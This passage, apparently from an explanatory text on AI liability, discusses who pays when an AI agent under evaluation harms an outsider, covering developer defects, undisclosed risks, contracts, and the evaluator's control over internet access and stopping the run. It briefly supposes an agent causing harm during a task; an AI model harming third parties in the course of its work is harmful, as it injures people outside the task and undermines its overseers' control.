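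The developer could share responsibility if a defect in the model contributed to the harm, or if the developer knew about a risk and didn't disclose it. A contract between the developer and the evaluator can divide the costs between them, but it normally can't remove an outsider's right to sue either one. Regardless of who a court would make pay, the evaluator has the clearest practical responsibility because it controls the agent's internet access and decides when to stop the run.
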